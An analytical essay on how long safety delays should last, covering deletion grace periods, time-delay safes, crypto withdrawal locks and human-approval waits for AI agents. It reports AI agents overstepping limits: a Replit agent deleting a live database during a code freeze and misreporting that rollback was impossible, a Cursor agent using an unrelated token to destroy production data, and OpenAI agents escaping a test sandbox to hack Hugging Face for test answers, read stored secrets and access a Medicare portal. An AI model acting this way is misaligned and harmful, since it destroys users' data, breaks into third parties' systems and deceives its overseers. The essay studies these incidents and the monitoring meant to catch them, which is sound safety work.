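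A company can reduce the conflict by treating the two kinds of deletion separately. An employee who clears out a shared folder may easily have made a mistake, so a long window makes sense. A customer who has proved her identity and asked for erasure has decided deliberately, so the company has little reason to protect her from that decision for three months. It does need to keep a list of such requests so that it can delete her data again if restoring an old backup brings it back.

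### Replit, July 2025

AI agents that write software can also run commands on live systems, and two of them deleted databases that businesses were using. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the agent at the time.

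In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him Replit couldn't roll back a database and that every earlier version was gone. He then found that the rollback worked, so the data survived. The Stack quotes text, apparently from Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback also reverses database changes. A user who believed the agent could have let a recovery period run out without trying to restore the data, so information about what is recoverable should come from the system that holds the copies.

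Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a program couldn't reach the live data. According to NDTV, he also pointed to the existing one-click restore and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

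### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

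Railway already had a recovery window for this kind of mistake. In March 2025 it had introduced a 48-hour wait before it destroyed a deleted project, because customers kept asking it to restore projects they had deleted by accident (Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025)). It didn't explain why it chose 48 hours. It later extended the wait to volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps:

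1. The system marks the volume with a time of destruction 48 hours ahead.
2. It emails the project's administrators.
3. It waits for somebody to cancel or for the time to run out.
4. If nobody cancels, it destroys the data. If the process itself fails, it clears the mark and reports the error.

The 48-hour wait applied only to deletions that people made on Railway's website. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's API, the interface for software, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff knew this before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, had deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for any kind of snapshot, and an employee replied that the 48 hours covered only the website. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers'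 automated scripts had always relied on the API carrying out instructions at once. That convention was reasonable when scripts did only what somebody had written in advance, but it left programs, which act faster than people, without the protection that people had on the website.

### Two days to reach thirty minutes of work

Crane noticed the loss almost immediately and wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars.

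Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took about 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In the rule T > D + R, D was minutes and R was about two days, nearly all of it spent finding out whether anyone could help. If Crane had been emailed an undo link, he could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon.

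Railway says it keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. It also says the API deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Its account doesn't make clear which copies it used or how long it keeps the offsite ones, so customers can't count on them for a recovery period. The reply to antjanlaban didn't mention the disaster backups.

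### What the new window covers

Within days, Railway applied the 48-hour wait to volume deletions through the API and to backup deletions (Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026)). It also promised to make clearer how much access each token gives.

For a database in constant use, 48 hours is ample, because customers complain within minutes. If somebody opens a database only once a month, they would discover only about 6% of mistaken deletions in that time by trying to use it, and would have to learn of the rest from the email. Because 48 hours can pass within a weekend, the 72 hours that LongForWisdom suggested for MakerDAO would suit Railway better, at very little extra cost.

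The wait has some drawbacks. A Railway customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* couldn't reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards his storage limit. Another, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw deleted volumes still listed, thought the command had failed and kept running it. Railway could fix both problems without shortening the window, by leaving deleted volumes out of the limit and labelling them clearly.

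The larger gap is that Railway's 48-hour wait covers deleted volumes but not data deleted inside a database. In May 2026 a customer posting as docrocket-mad described losing a company's bookings and financial records this way, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The volume was intact, so the wait never started, and without backups Railway couldn't undo the command. An agent with a database password can do the same damage as the one at PocketOS without calling Railway's API.

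For deleting individual files from a volume, Railway uses a block instead of an undo window. Its documentation says the delete command won't run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it. That should stop an agent that uses the command as intended, but the agent at PocketOS did its damage by sending a request straight to the API.

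## Time-delay safes and withdrawal delays against attackers

Some delays work by deterring attackers. A robber who knows that a pharmacy safe will stay shut for five minutes after the clerk enters the code, and who can't risk waiting in the shop that long, won't attempt the robbery. Such a delay has to be longer than the attacker is willing to risk waiting.

### How long a wait puts a robber off

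Suppose a robber would get loot worth G. While he waits, he has a constant chance μ of capture in each minute. Capture costs him S, which puts a money value on prison, and the attempt costs him k whatever happens, for things like a stolen car. His chance of still being free after a delay of T minutes is e^(−μT), so his expected gain is

V(T) = e^(−μT) · G − (1 − e^(−μT)) · S − k

The attempt stops paying when this reaches zero, which means

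e^(−μT) · (G + S) = k + S

T = (1/μ) ln((G + S)/(k + S))

Take loot of $40,000, a penalty of $20,000, costs of $1,000 and one capture per ten minutes on average.

1. G + S is $60,000 and k + S is $21,000, a ratio of 2.86.
2. The natural logarithm of 2.86 is 1.05.
3. Multiplying by ten minutes gives about 10.5 minutes.

The robber expects to gain $39,000 with no delay and still expects about $15,400 with a five-minute delay, so five minutes would deter only robbers who expect less than about $14,600 in loot.

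| Change to the example | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 minutes |
| Loot of $80,000 | 15.6 minutes |
| Penalty of $40,000 | 6.7 minutes |
| One capture per 5 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| One capture per 20 minutes | 21 minutes |

The capture rate is the hardest input to estimate, but bank robberies offer a rough check. According to Quartz, the economists Giovanni Mastrobuoni and David Rivers studied nearly 5,000 Italian bank robberies, in which robbers stayed 4 minutes and 16 seconds and took €16,000 on average. Each extra minute brought in about €1,400 more, yet most robbers left within three minutes because the risk of capture was rising. A robber who weighs the extra loot against that risk leaves when the next minute's takings equal μ(G + S). If the penalty is half the loot, as in the example, μ is about 6% a minute, or one capture per 17 minutes, and the delay needed rises to 18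 minutes. Alarms may also help less than people expect. Clarke (1991), writing on Australian banks, reports that staff set off alarms in about 90% of robberies, but cites an American figure that alarms contributed to an arrest in only 6.4% of solved cases.

A constant μ is also a simplification. If the police reliably take eight minutes to arrive, a five-minute delay adds little danger for the robber, but a nine-minute delay adds a lot.

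### Telling the robber

A delay meant to catch errors works just as well if nobody announces it. The payment company could keep its 17-hour wait secret and catch at least as many wrong changes. But a secret delay on a safe doesn't deter a robber from entering, because he learns of it only once he is inside and threatening the staff. By then he has already spent k, so he leaves only if the wait is longer than (1/μ) ln((G + S)/S), which is 11 minutes in the example.

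Pharmacies put up signs because robbers need to know that there is a wait, though not exactly how long it is. Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, said only that its safes stay locked for "several minutes", according to Drug Topics.

A delay can also move robberies to other shops. If a robber could make a profit of V at a shop with no delay, the protected shop only has to be less attractive than that one to deter him, so k + S in the formula becomes k + S + V. If V is $15,400, a five-minute delay is enough to send him to the other shop.

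### The night-time lock

In the 1860s, better combination locks made bank safes hard to break into, so robbers went after the people who knew the combination. *Short-lived time lock companies* describes how they broke into the home of a cashier or bank president at night and forced him to reveal it. A 1929 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past dates the worst of these attacks to between 1867 and 1875, and attributes them to the combination lock.

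A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination. The patent *Improvement in time-locks* explains that burglars can force whoever holds the combination or key to open the door. Time locks existed by 1831, but bankers disliked a lock that kept them out too, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. Kidnappings changed their minds. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* dates the first time lock made on a large commercial scale to 1874.

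In May 1875 a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and demanded that he open the vault. The bank had fitted a time lock a few days earlier, and the gang left without hurting anyone. The following January, robbers in Northampton, Massachusetts, tortured a cashier until he gave up the combination, then took $1.6 million in cash and securities.

These are two anecdotes, but the length of a time lock hardly needs better evidence. The lock can run from Friday evening to Monday morning because nobody has an honest reason to open the vault at the weekend. The delay causes almost no disruption while the bank is closed but far more once it opens, so protecting the vault during business hours requires a time-delay safe instead.

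### Five minutes in Canadian pharmacies

The best data on time-delay safes come from Canada, where pharmacies use them to store opioids that sell well on the street. British Columbia made the safes compulsory in September 2015, with a minimum delay of five minutes. Alberta followed in July 2022 and Ontario in 2023. OPA (2023), from the Ontario pharmacists' association, found that every province with such a rule used five minutes, so the provinces seem to have copied the number from each other.

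When British Columbia announced its rule, Abbotsford News reported that the average pharmacy robbery took less than two minutes, and some took less than 35 seconds. This is the closest thing to a reason for the five-minute delay, which more than triples the average time in the shop. Comparing the delay with the length of a robbery is a sensible way to find a lower limit, but it doesn't show that four minutes would be too short or that ten would be better.

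Robberies fell steeply after each rule. The table gives monthly rates calculated from counts in the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016), the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023), and a report by Global News (2024).

| Place | Before | After | Fall in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 41 from January to mid-September 2015 | 8 in the next ten months | 83% |
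| Calgary | 89 in 2021 | 3 from January to late September 2023 | 95% |
| Toronto | 60 by April 2023 | 10 by April 2024 | 83% |

American chains report similar results. Walgreens claimed a 76% fall in robbery rates across 1,400 stores, according to Global News. CVS Health reported a 70% fall in Indianapolis but a 50% fall across all the places where it uses the safes, according to the radio station 96.7 The Eagle.

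### Is it the safes?

Regulators tend to act when robberies are at a peak, and peaks often subside anyway. Figures from Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025), for an area next to Toronto, show how much this matters. Pharmacy robberies rose by 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, then fell by 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. The two falls amount to a drop of about 90%, but the rises had multiplied robberies nearly seventeenfold, so the 2024 level was still about 70% above that of 2020.

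The evidence from Calgary is more convincing. The city had 58 pharmacy robberies in 2022, and the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *3 Ways Time-Delayed Safes Make Pharmacies and Communities Safer* (2023) gives 14 for the second half of that year. That leaves 44 for the first half, the same pace as in 2021, so robberies didn't start to fall until the rule took effect. There were three robberies in 2023, and in each one staff had left the safe open.

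*An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies* (Andresen, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the only peer-reviewed test, compares monthly robbery counts before and after British Columbia's rule. It estimates that robberies fell by 94% in Vancouver, or 83% when the model included more controls. Colleges in Alberta and Ontario have quoted the 94% as if it applied to the whole province. Robberies fell by about 20% a month in the rest of the Lower Mainland and in the Interior, though the Interior result was only weakly significant, and there was no detectable effect on Vancouver Island. Robberies in Vancouver had begun to fall in 2014, a year before the rule, although Andresen and colleagues attribute that to two unusual months in 2013. A general decline in crime doesn't explain the Vancouver result, because other kinds of robbery there had been falling steadily for years while pharmacy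 robberies rose.

The rule also required cameras, motion sensors and signs, and no study separates their effects from that of the delay. The college that wrote the rule paid for the study and employed one of the co-authors, but the paper declares no competing interests.

Ekblom's older study of British sub-post offices shows why these checks matter. Robberies there fell to less than half their peak after a security initiative, but robberies of other London premises had peaked at about the same time. The Canadian rules took effect in different years, and robberies dropped soon after each one, so coincidence is much less likely. The safes probably prevent many robberies, though perhaps fewer than the headline figures suggest.

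### Other shops and the people behind the counter

In a study of Swiss banks, Grandjean (1990) describes two standard objections to this kind of protection: robbers will move to other targets, or they will turn to more violent methods.

A province-wide rule leaves robbers no unprotected pharmacies to move to, which is one of the Ontario college's arguments for it. Robbers don't seem to have moved between provinces much. Alberta's wave of robberies began more than four years after British Columbia's rule, and robberies in Peel had tripled before Alberta acted. A chain that protects only its own stores may well push robbers towards nearby independent shops, which the chains' figures don't cover. Some robbers may also have switched to breaking in at night, since Andresen and colleagues couldn't count burglaries.

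The risk to staff is the more serious objection. Jakleen Abdelmalak, an Ontario pharmacist quoted in insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*, thinks some robbers will wait five or ten minutes, which puts staff in more danger. Bank employees had the same worry about a proposed 15-minute vault delay, according to Hurst's forum post *Time Delay Locks* (2001). But Morrison, who chairs the board of Ontario's college, says there is no evidence of added risk. In one 2023 case in Oakville, two men with a knife and a hammer left when staff told them about the delay (Halton Regional Police Service, 2023).

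Nobody seems to have published injuries per robbery before and after the safes were installed, which would settle whether they make staff safer. If robberies fall by 80%, each remaining one would have to be more than five times as likely to injure somebody for staff to be worse off. That seems unlikely for a five-minute wait but becomes more plausible with longer waits.

Longer delays also tempt staff to bypass them. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight* lists pharmacies that used override codes, set the delay below five minutes or kept narcotics outside the safe. A detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy had often seen safes left open. A five-minute delay that staff use protects better than a ten-minute delay on a safe they leave open.

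### A thief who can wait at home

For a thief with a stolen password, μ is close to zero, so his expected gain is about G − k however long the delay, unless the owner notices and cancels. If she notices at a constant rate λ and the thief loses nothing but his time, the attempt stops paying at

T = (1/λ) ln(G/k)

With $40,000 at stake, attack costs of $1,000 and an owner who takes two days on average to notice, the delay must be 7.4 days to make the attack unprofitable. Remote attacks often cost much less, and at $10 the delay would have to be nearly 17 days. Most services settle for catching a good share of thefts instead, which requires a delay longer than the time needed to detect and react to them.

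Their delays vary with how quickly an owner is likely to notice:

- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced "vaults" in 2014 that hold each withdrawal for 48 hours, email the customer and let her cancel.
- Binance, another exchange, has suspended withdrawals for 24 hours after a password change. A thief often changes the password to lock the owner out, so the hold starts just when she finds that she can't log in.
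- Bitkey, a bitcoin wallet, makes anyone who wants to replace a lost phone or key device wait seven days, and notifies the owner so that she can stop a false claim.
- Apple's Stolen Device Protection, which it released in January 2024, imposes a one-hour wait before somebody can change the passcode or account password on an iPhone away from familiar places.

These companies all give much the same reason for the delay, which is to give the real owner a chance to step in. None seems to have published a calculation to support the length it chose. If a customer checks her account or email every 12 hours on average, a 24-hour hold gives her an 86% chance of noticing in time. If she checks once a week on average, the chance is 13%. A thief who also controls her email can delete the warning.

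Apple's delay is only an hour because people quickly notice that their phones are gone. Thieves had been watching people type their passcodes in bars, then stealing the phones and locking the owners out of their accounts. Apple says the delay gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. The phone also requires the owner's face or fingerprint before and after the hour, which a thief who has fled can't supply. The delay therefore matters most when the thief is holding the owner, which is hard to do for an hour in the street. By default, though, the protection doesn't apply at home, where a thief can hold somebody for longer without being seen.

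### Withdrawal locks against kidnappers

Violence against people who hold cryptocurrency has revived the cashier's problem of the 1860s. A password or fingerprint doesn't protect owners who can be forced to use it. Losses from these "wrench attacks" have reached $30 million so far in 2026, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026). That is about a tenth of what thieves took from Drift in one day, but the harm to the victims isn't only financial.

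At least one company has designed a delay specifically for this threat. SwissBorg, a cryptocurrency platform, lets customers block all outgoing withdrawals for 1 to 90 days, and not even its support staff can shorten the wait, according to Cryptoast's promotional article *SwissBorg dévoile Withdrawal Protection*. Customers can still trade within the app. The other companies' vaults, password holds and recovery delays mainly address remote theft, so the change in design looks limited so far.

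SwissBorg lets the customer choose the length, and the deterrence formula can suggest one. Suppose kidnappers want $1 million, count capture as a $500,000 loss, spend $20,000 on the attempt, and would be caught on average two days after the victim goes missing. The attempt stops being profitable when the lock lasts about 2.1 days, so one day is too short and a week is ample. If they have a good hiding place and would be caught after ten days on average, the lock has to last nearly 11 days. The victim must also be able to cancel the withdrawal once he is free, or the kidnappers could release him and collect later.

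A pharmacy can post a sign about its time-delay safe, but a similar sign on the home of a cryptocurrency owner with a withdrawal lock would attract attackers. Because attackers can't tell who has switched the lock on, it deters them only if so many owners use it that they expect to encounter it. An optional setting probably won't become that common soon.

Kidnappers can also demand money from someone other than the person they abduct. In January 2025 a gang abducted David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet company Ledger, and sent the ransom demand to an associate. A lock on Balland's own accounts would not have affected that demand.

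The lock can also keep its owner from withdrawing money from a failing platform. In November 2022, customers of the exchange FTX had about six days between the first damaging press report and the halt to withdrawals. Anyone with a seven-day lock would have been unable to withdraw in time, and a customer who chooses 90 days is relying on the platform to stay solvent for at least that long.

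## How long an AI agent should wait for a person

An AI agent that asks a person for permission needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes. A research group at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000, when it gave its members software assistants called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put their users forward as speakers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed and develops a better rule.

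At first, an assistant that had asked a question waited indefinitely. If a user didn't say whether he was coming to a meeting, his colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The group then added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted on a guess based on the user's past choices. That helped, but some assistants still made bad mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples.
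- One ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give, also after a timeout.
- One postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies come at a constant rate, an assistant that waits five minutes will receive 63% of the answers from desks, 8% of those from handhelds and 0.2% of those about talks.

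### When to stop waiting

Suppose an agent asks a person, waits up to a time T, and then acts alone. Let Qp be the value of the person's decision, Qa the value of the agent's, and W(t) the total cost of having waited until time t. If r(t) is the rate at which replies arrive at time t and S(T) is the chance that none has arrived by T, the expected value of the plan is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) · (Qp − W(t)) dt + S(T) · (Qa − W(T))

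The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the last term covers silence. Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating this kind of formula gives the best time to take the decision back. If Qp and Qa don't change over time, the terms in W(T) cancel and leave

h(T) · (Qp − Qa) = W′(T)

Here h(T) is the hazard rate of a reply, r(T)/S(T), and W′(T) is the loss from waiting one more minute. The agent should keep waiting while the left side is larger. Azure's rule for rebooting a machine has the same form.

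Suppose keeping colleagues waiting costs $1 a minute at first, and this rate doubles every five minutes. The best time to stop waiting depends on how fast the person usually answers and how much better her decision is:

| Average reply time | Her decision is worth $100 more | Her decision is worth $1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (at her desk) | 21.6 minutes | 38.2 minutes |
| 1 hour (on a handheld) | 3.7 minutes | 20.3 minutes |

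The agent should give up sooner on a person who answers slowly, because another minute of waiting is less likely to bring a reply. The chance is 20% for someone at a desk, but less than 2% for someone on a handheld device.

If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate instead, and replies come at a constant rate, the agent should either act at once or wait until the person replies, for the same reason as at Azure. A time limit makes sense when each extra minute of delay adds a greater loss than the last, or when a long silence makes it likely that the person has gone home.

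### Buying more time

An agent can also reduce the cost of waiting by postponing the meeting. If it postpones by 15 minutes, the cost of each further minute drops back to what it was 15 minutes earlier. In the $100 example, suppose the agent does this after 3.7 minutes, when it would otherwise give up on the user with the handheld. She has a 22% chance of replying in the next 15 minutes, which is worth about $22, and the extra waiting costs about $9, so postponing is worthwhile if the inconvenience to everyone else costs less than $13. Postponing hardly matters for the user at her desk, because there is a 99% chance that she will have answered before the agent would give up.

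The model also accounts for the meeting that moved almost 50 times. Each five-minute postponement did little harm by itself, and the assistant never added up the harm. The new version planned the whole sequence in advance, penalized repeated postponements more heavily and did not allow a fourth. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the model scored acting at once at 14.8, asking first and then acting at 41.9, and waiting indefinitely at −277.

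Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier mistakes during seven months of use by ten people, covering nearly 700 meetings. They were testing their own system on their own research group, and few of its errors could do worse than waste an hour. Some users also changed their habits, arriving a minute or two early so that the assistant wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

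### What silence should mean

In the formula, Qa is the value of whatever happens if nobody answers. That can be the action or its cancellation, so the same reasoning can be used to choose which one should be the default when the wait expires.

Take two tasks in which one proposal in 100 is wrong. In the reversible task, the agent reorganises a shared folder. Putting a wrong change right costs $40, and cancelling a correct one wastes $10 of work. In the irreversible task, it sends $20,000 to a new supplier. Nobody can recover a wrong payment, and cancelling a correct one costs $50 in late fees and extra work. The person always gives the right answer, after an hour on average, and the agent waits one hour. Leaving out the cost of the wait itself, the expected losses are:

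| Task | If nobody answers | Person reachable | Person away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | The agent acts | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| Folder | The agent cancels | $3.64 | $9.90 |
| Payment | The agent acts | $74 | $200 |
| Payment | The agent cancels | $18 | $50 |

If the person doesn't reply, acting is far better for the folder and cancelling is better for the payment. A longer delay wouldn't change either result, because the lack of a reply isn't evidence of whether the proposal is right. The default does affect how long the agent should wait. With the payment, it should keep waiting as long as another hour costs less than $200 if it will act without a reply, or less than $50 if it will cancel.

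Asking a person about the folder is hardly worthwhile, since acting without asking loses 40 cents on average. Scerri and colleagues suggest as future work that an agent could make reversible decisions itself and let the user undo them, much as a trash folder lets users restore deleted items.

Cancelling isn't always safe. When Friday's five minutes ran out, cancelling the research meeting was a mistake. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The default should be whichever outcome is easiest to put right, and for a half-finished job that may mean finishing it.

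### More actions than a person can review

The discussion so far assumes that the person has only one question to answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that sending someone many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely, but they leave this out of their model.

Suppose one reviewer checks actions in the order they arrive, taking five minutes each on average, or 12 an hour. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average of 1/(12 − a) hours from an action's arrival to the end of its review, where a is the number of actions arriving per hour. For her to review 99% of actions in time, the delay has to be ln(100)/(12 − a) hours.

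| Actions per hour | Average time until reviewed | Delay needed to review 99% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 11 | 1 hour | 4.6 hours |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit | No delay is long enough |

At 15 actions an hour, the backlog grows by three every hour. After 16 hours of work, a new action waits four hours for review, and after 32 hours it waits eight. A four-hour delay therefore becomes too short on the second or third working day, and an eight-hour delay by the end of the fourth.

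What happens next depends on the default for unreviewed actions. If they go ahead when nobody responds and the reviewer keeps working in order, every action she opens has already taken effect, so her work prevents nothing. If she skips the expired ones, she can still check 12 of every 15. The detection curve then levels off at 80% however long the delay is, and errors in the other 20% go undetected. If the default is to cancel them instead, no dangerous action gets through unreviewed, but the agents lose three actions an hour. If the agents queue those actions again, the reviewer falls behind even faster.

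The remedy is to send her fewer actions. If an automatic check could safely clear a third of them, 10 an hour would remain, and a delay of 2.3 hours would be enough for 99% of those. Waghmare and Sufi counted 1,904 approval requests in their replay of recorded agent runs. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 20 working days to get through them.

### How long unwanted actions went unnoticed in 2026

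These calculations assume that someone is looking at what the agents do. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI agents got into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI took days or weeks to find out.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off the access on 13 July, according to its own report, as described in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July.

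The other incident happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia), when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no individual patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had a record of the access by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs, and emailed the agency in charge on 10 September.

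| Event | Time since the access began |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents | About 2 days |
| OpenAI links the Hugging Face attack to its agents | About 9 days |
| OpenAI has a record of the Medicare access | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the Australian agency | 83 days |
| The agency reads the email | 84 days |

OpenAI's detection times come mostly from its own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. That period ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The Australian government also says that OpenAI found out about the Medicare portal incident in August and gave notice on 10 September (BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized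 access to Australian health portal*).

A delay of minutes or hours on the agents' requests, or even Railway's 48 hours, would have ended long before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. The delay would have had to last more than a week in one case, and possibly nearly eight weeks in the other, for OpenAI to notice in time. It would also have helped only if the requests had passed through the queue, and the agents in the July tests had found a way around the network controls.

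The agency's staff checked its inbox in a "daily sweep", but nobody read an email from OpenAI that arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. If an agent had emailed a question there and been set to act after a day without a reply, it would have gone ahead before anyone read the question.

### Alerts that didn't stop anything

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the July intrusion. A team there saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't grasp what this meant (OpenAI's account of the incident). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken control of it and rebuilt it. The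 tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Detection time ended when somebody understood the first alert well enough to act on it, not when the alert arrived. No monitor can guarantee that understanding.

Even when people took an alert seriously, the agents had hours to keep working. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California, where OpenAI is based. Its report doesn't give the hour as a reason for what followed. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

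### A limit of thirty minutes

OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to concerns raised by an automated monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds "within a short period of time".

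If staff had met both targets on 19 July, they would have paused the agents by about 13:00, well before the agents read the secrets. The new burden of proof probably matters as much as the speed. In June, staff could leave the agents running if they thought stopping was unnecessary, but under the new rule they have to be sure the alarm is false.

OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 30 minutes. The record of 11 July suggests that a wait of that length is short enough to limit the damage but not to prevent it. The agents shared stolen credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, but did not run their own commands there for another 11 hours. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days, but OpenAI made that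 judgement after studying exactly what the agents had done.

Faster monitoring shortens the delay a company needs. If the payment company's staff noticed errors after 30 minutes on average instead of six hours, its best delay would fall from 16.9 hours to about 2.6 hours, and its total cost per change would fall from $2,290 to about $315.

Other guidance, such as the Singapore Consensus's principle of interruptibility, covers the pause but not its length. OpenAI recommends that customers of Codex, its programming agent, use a mode in which another model reviews risky steps before they run, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on the July runs, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Such a reviewer can also keep the queue short enough for people to handle, if it doesn't pass along too many false alarms.

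Staff can also handle only so many alerts. If each one takes up to 30 minutes to settle, one person on call can be sure of settling only two an hour. If a rule pauses the agents when staff run out of time, too many alerts at once would halt harmless tests. OpenAI would lose some computing time but could run the tests again.
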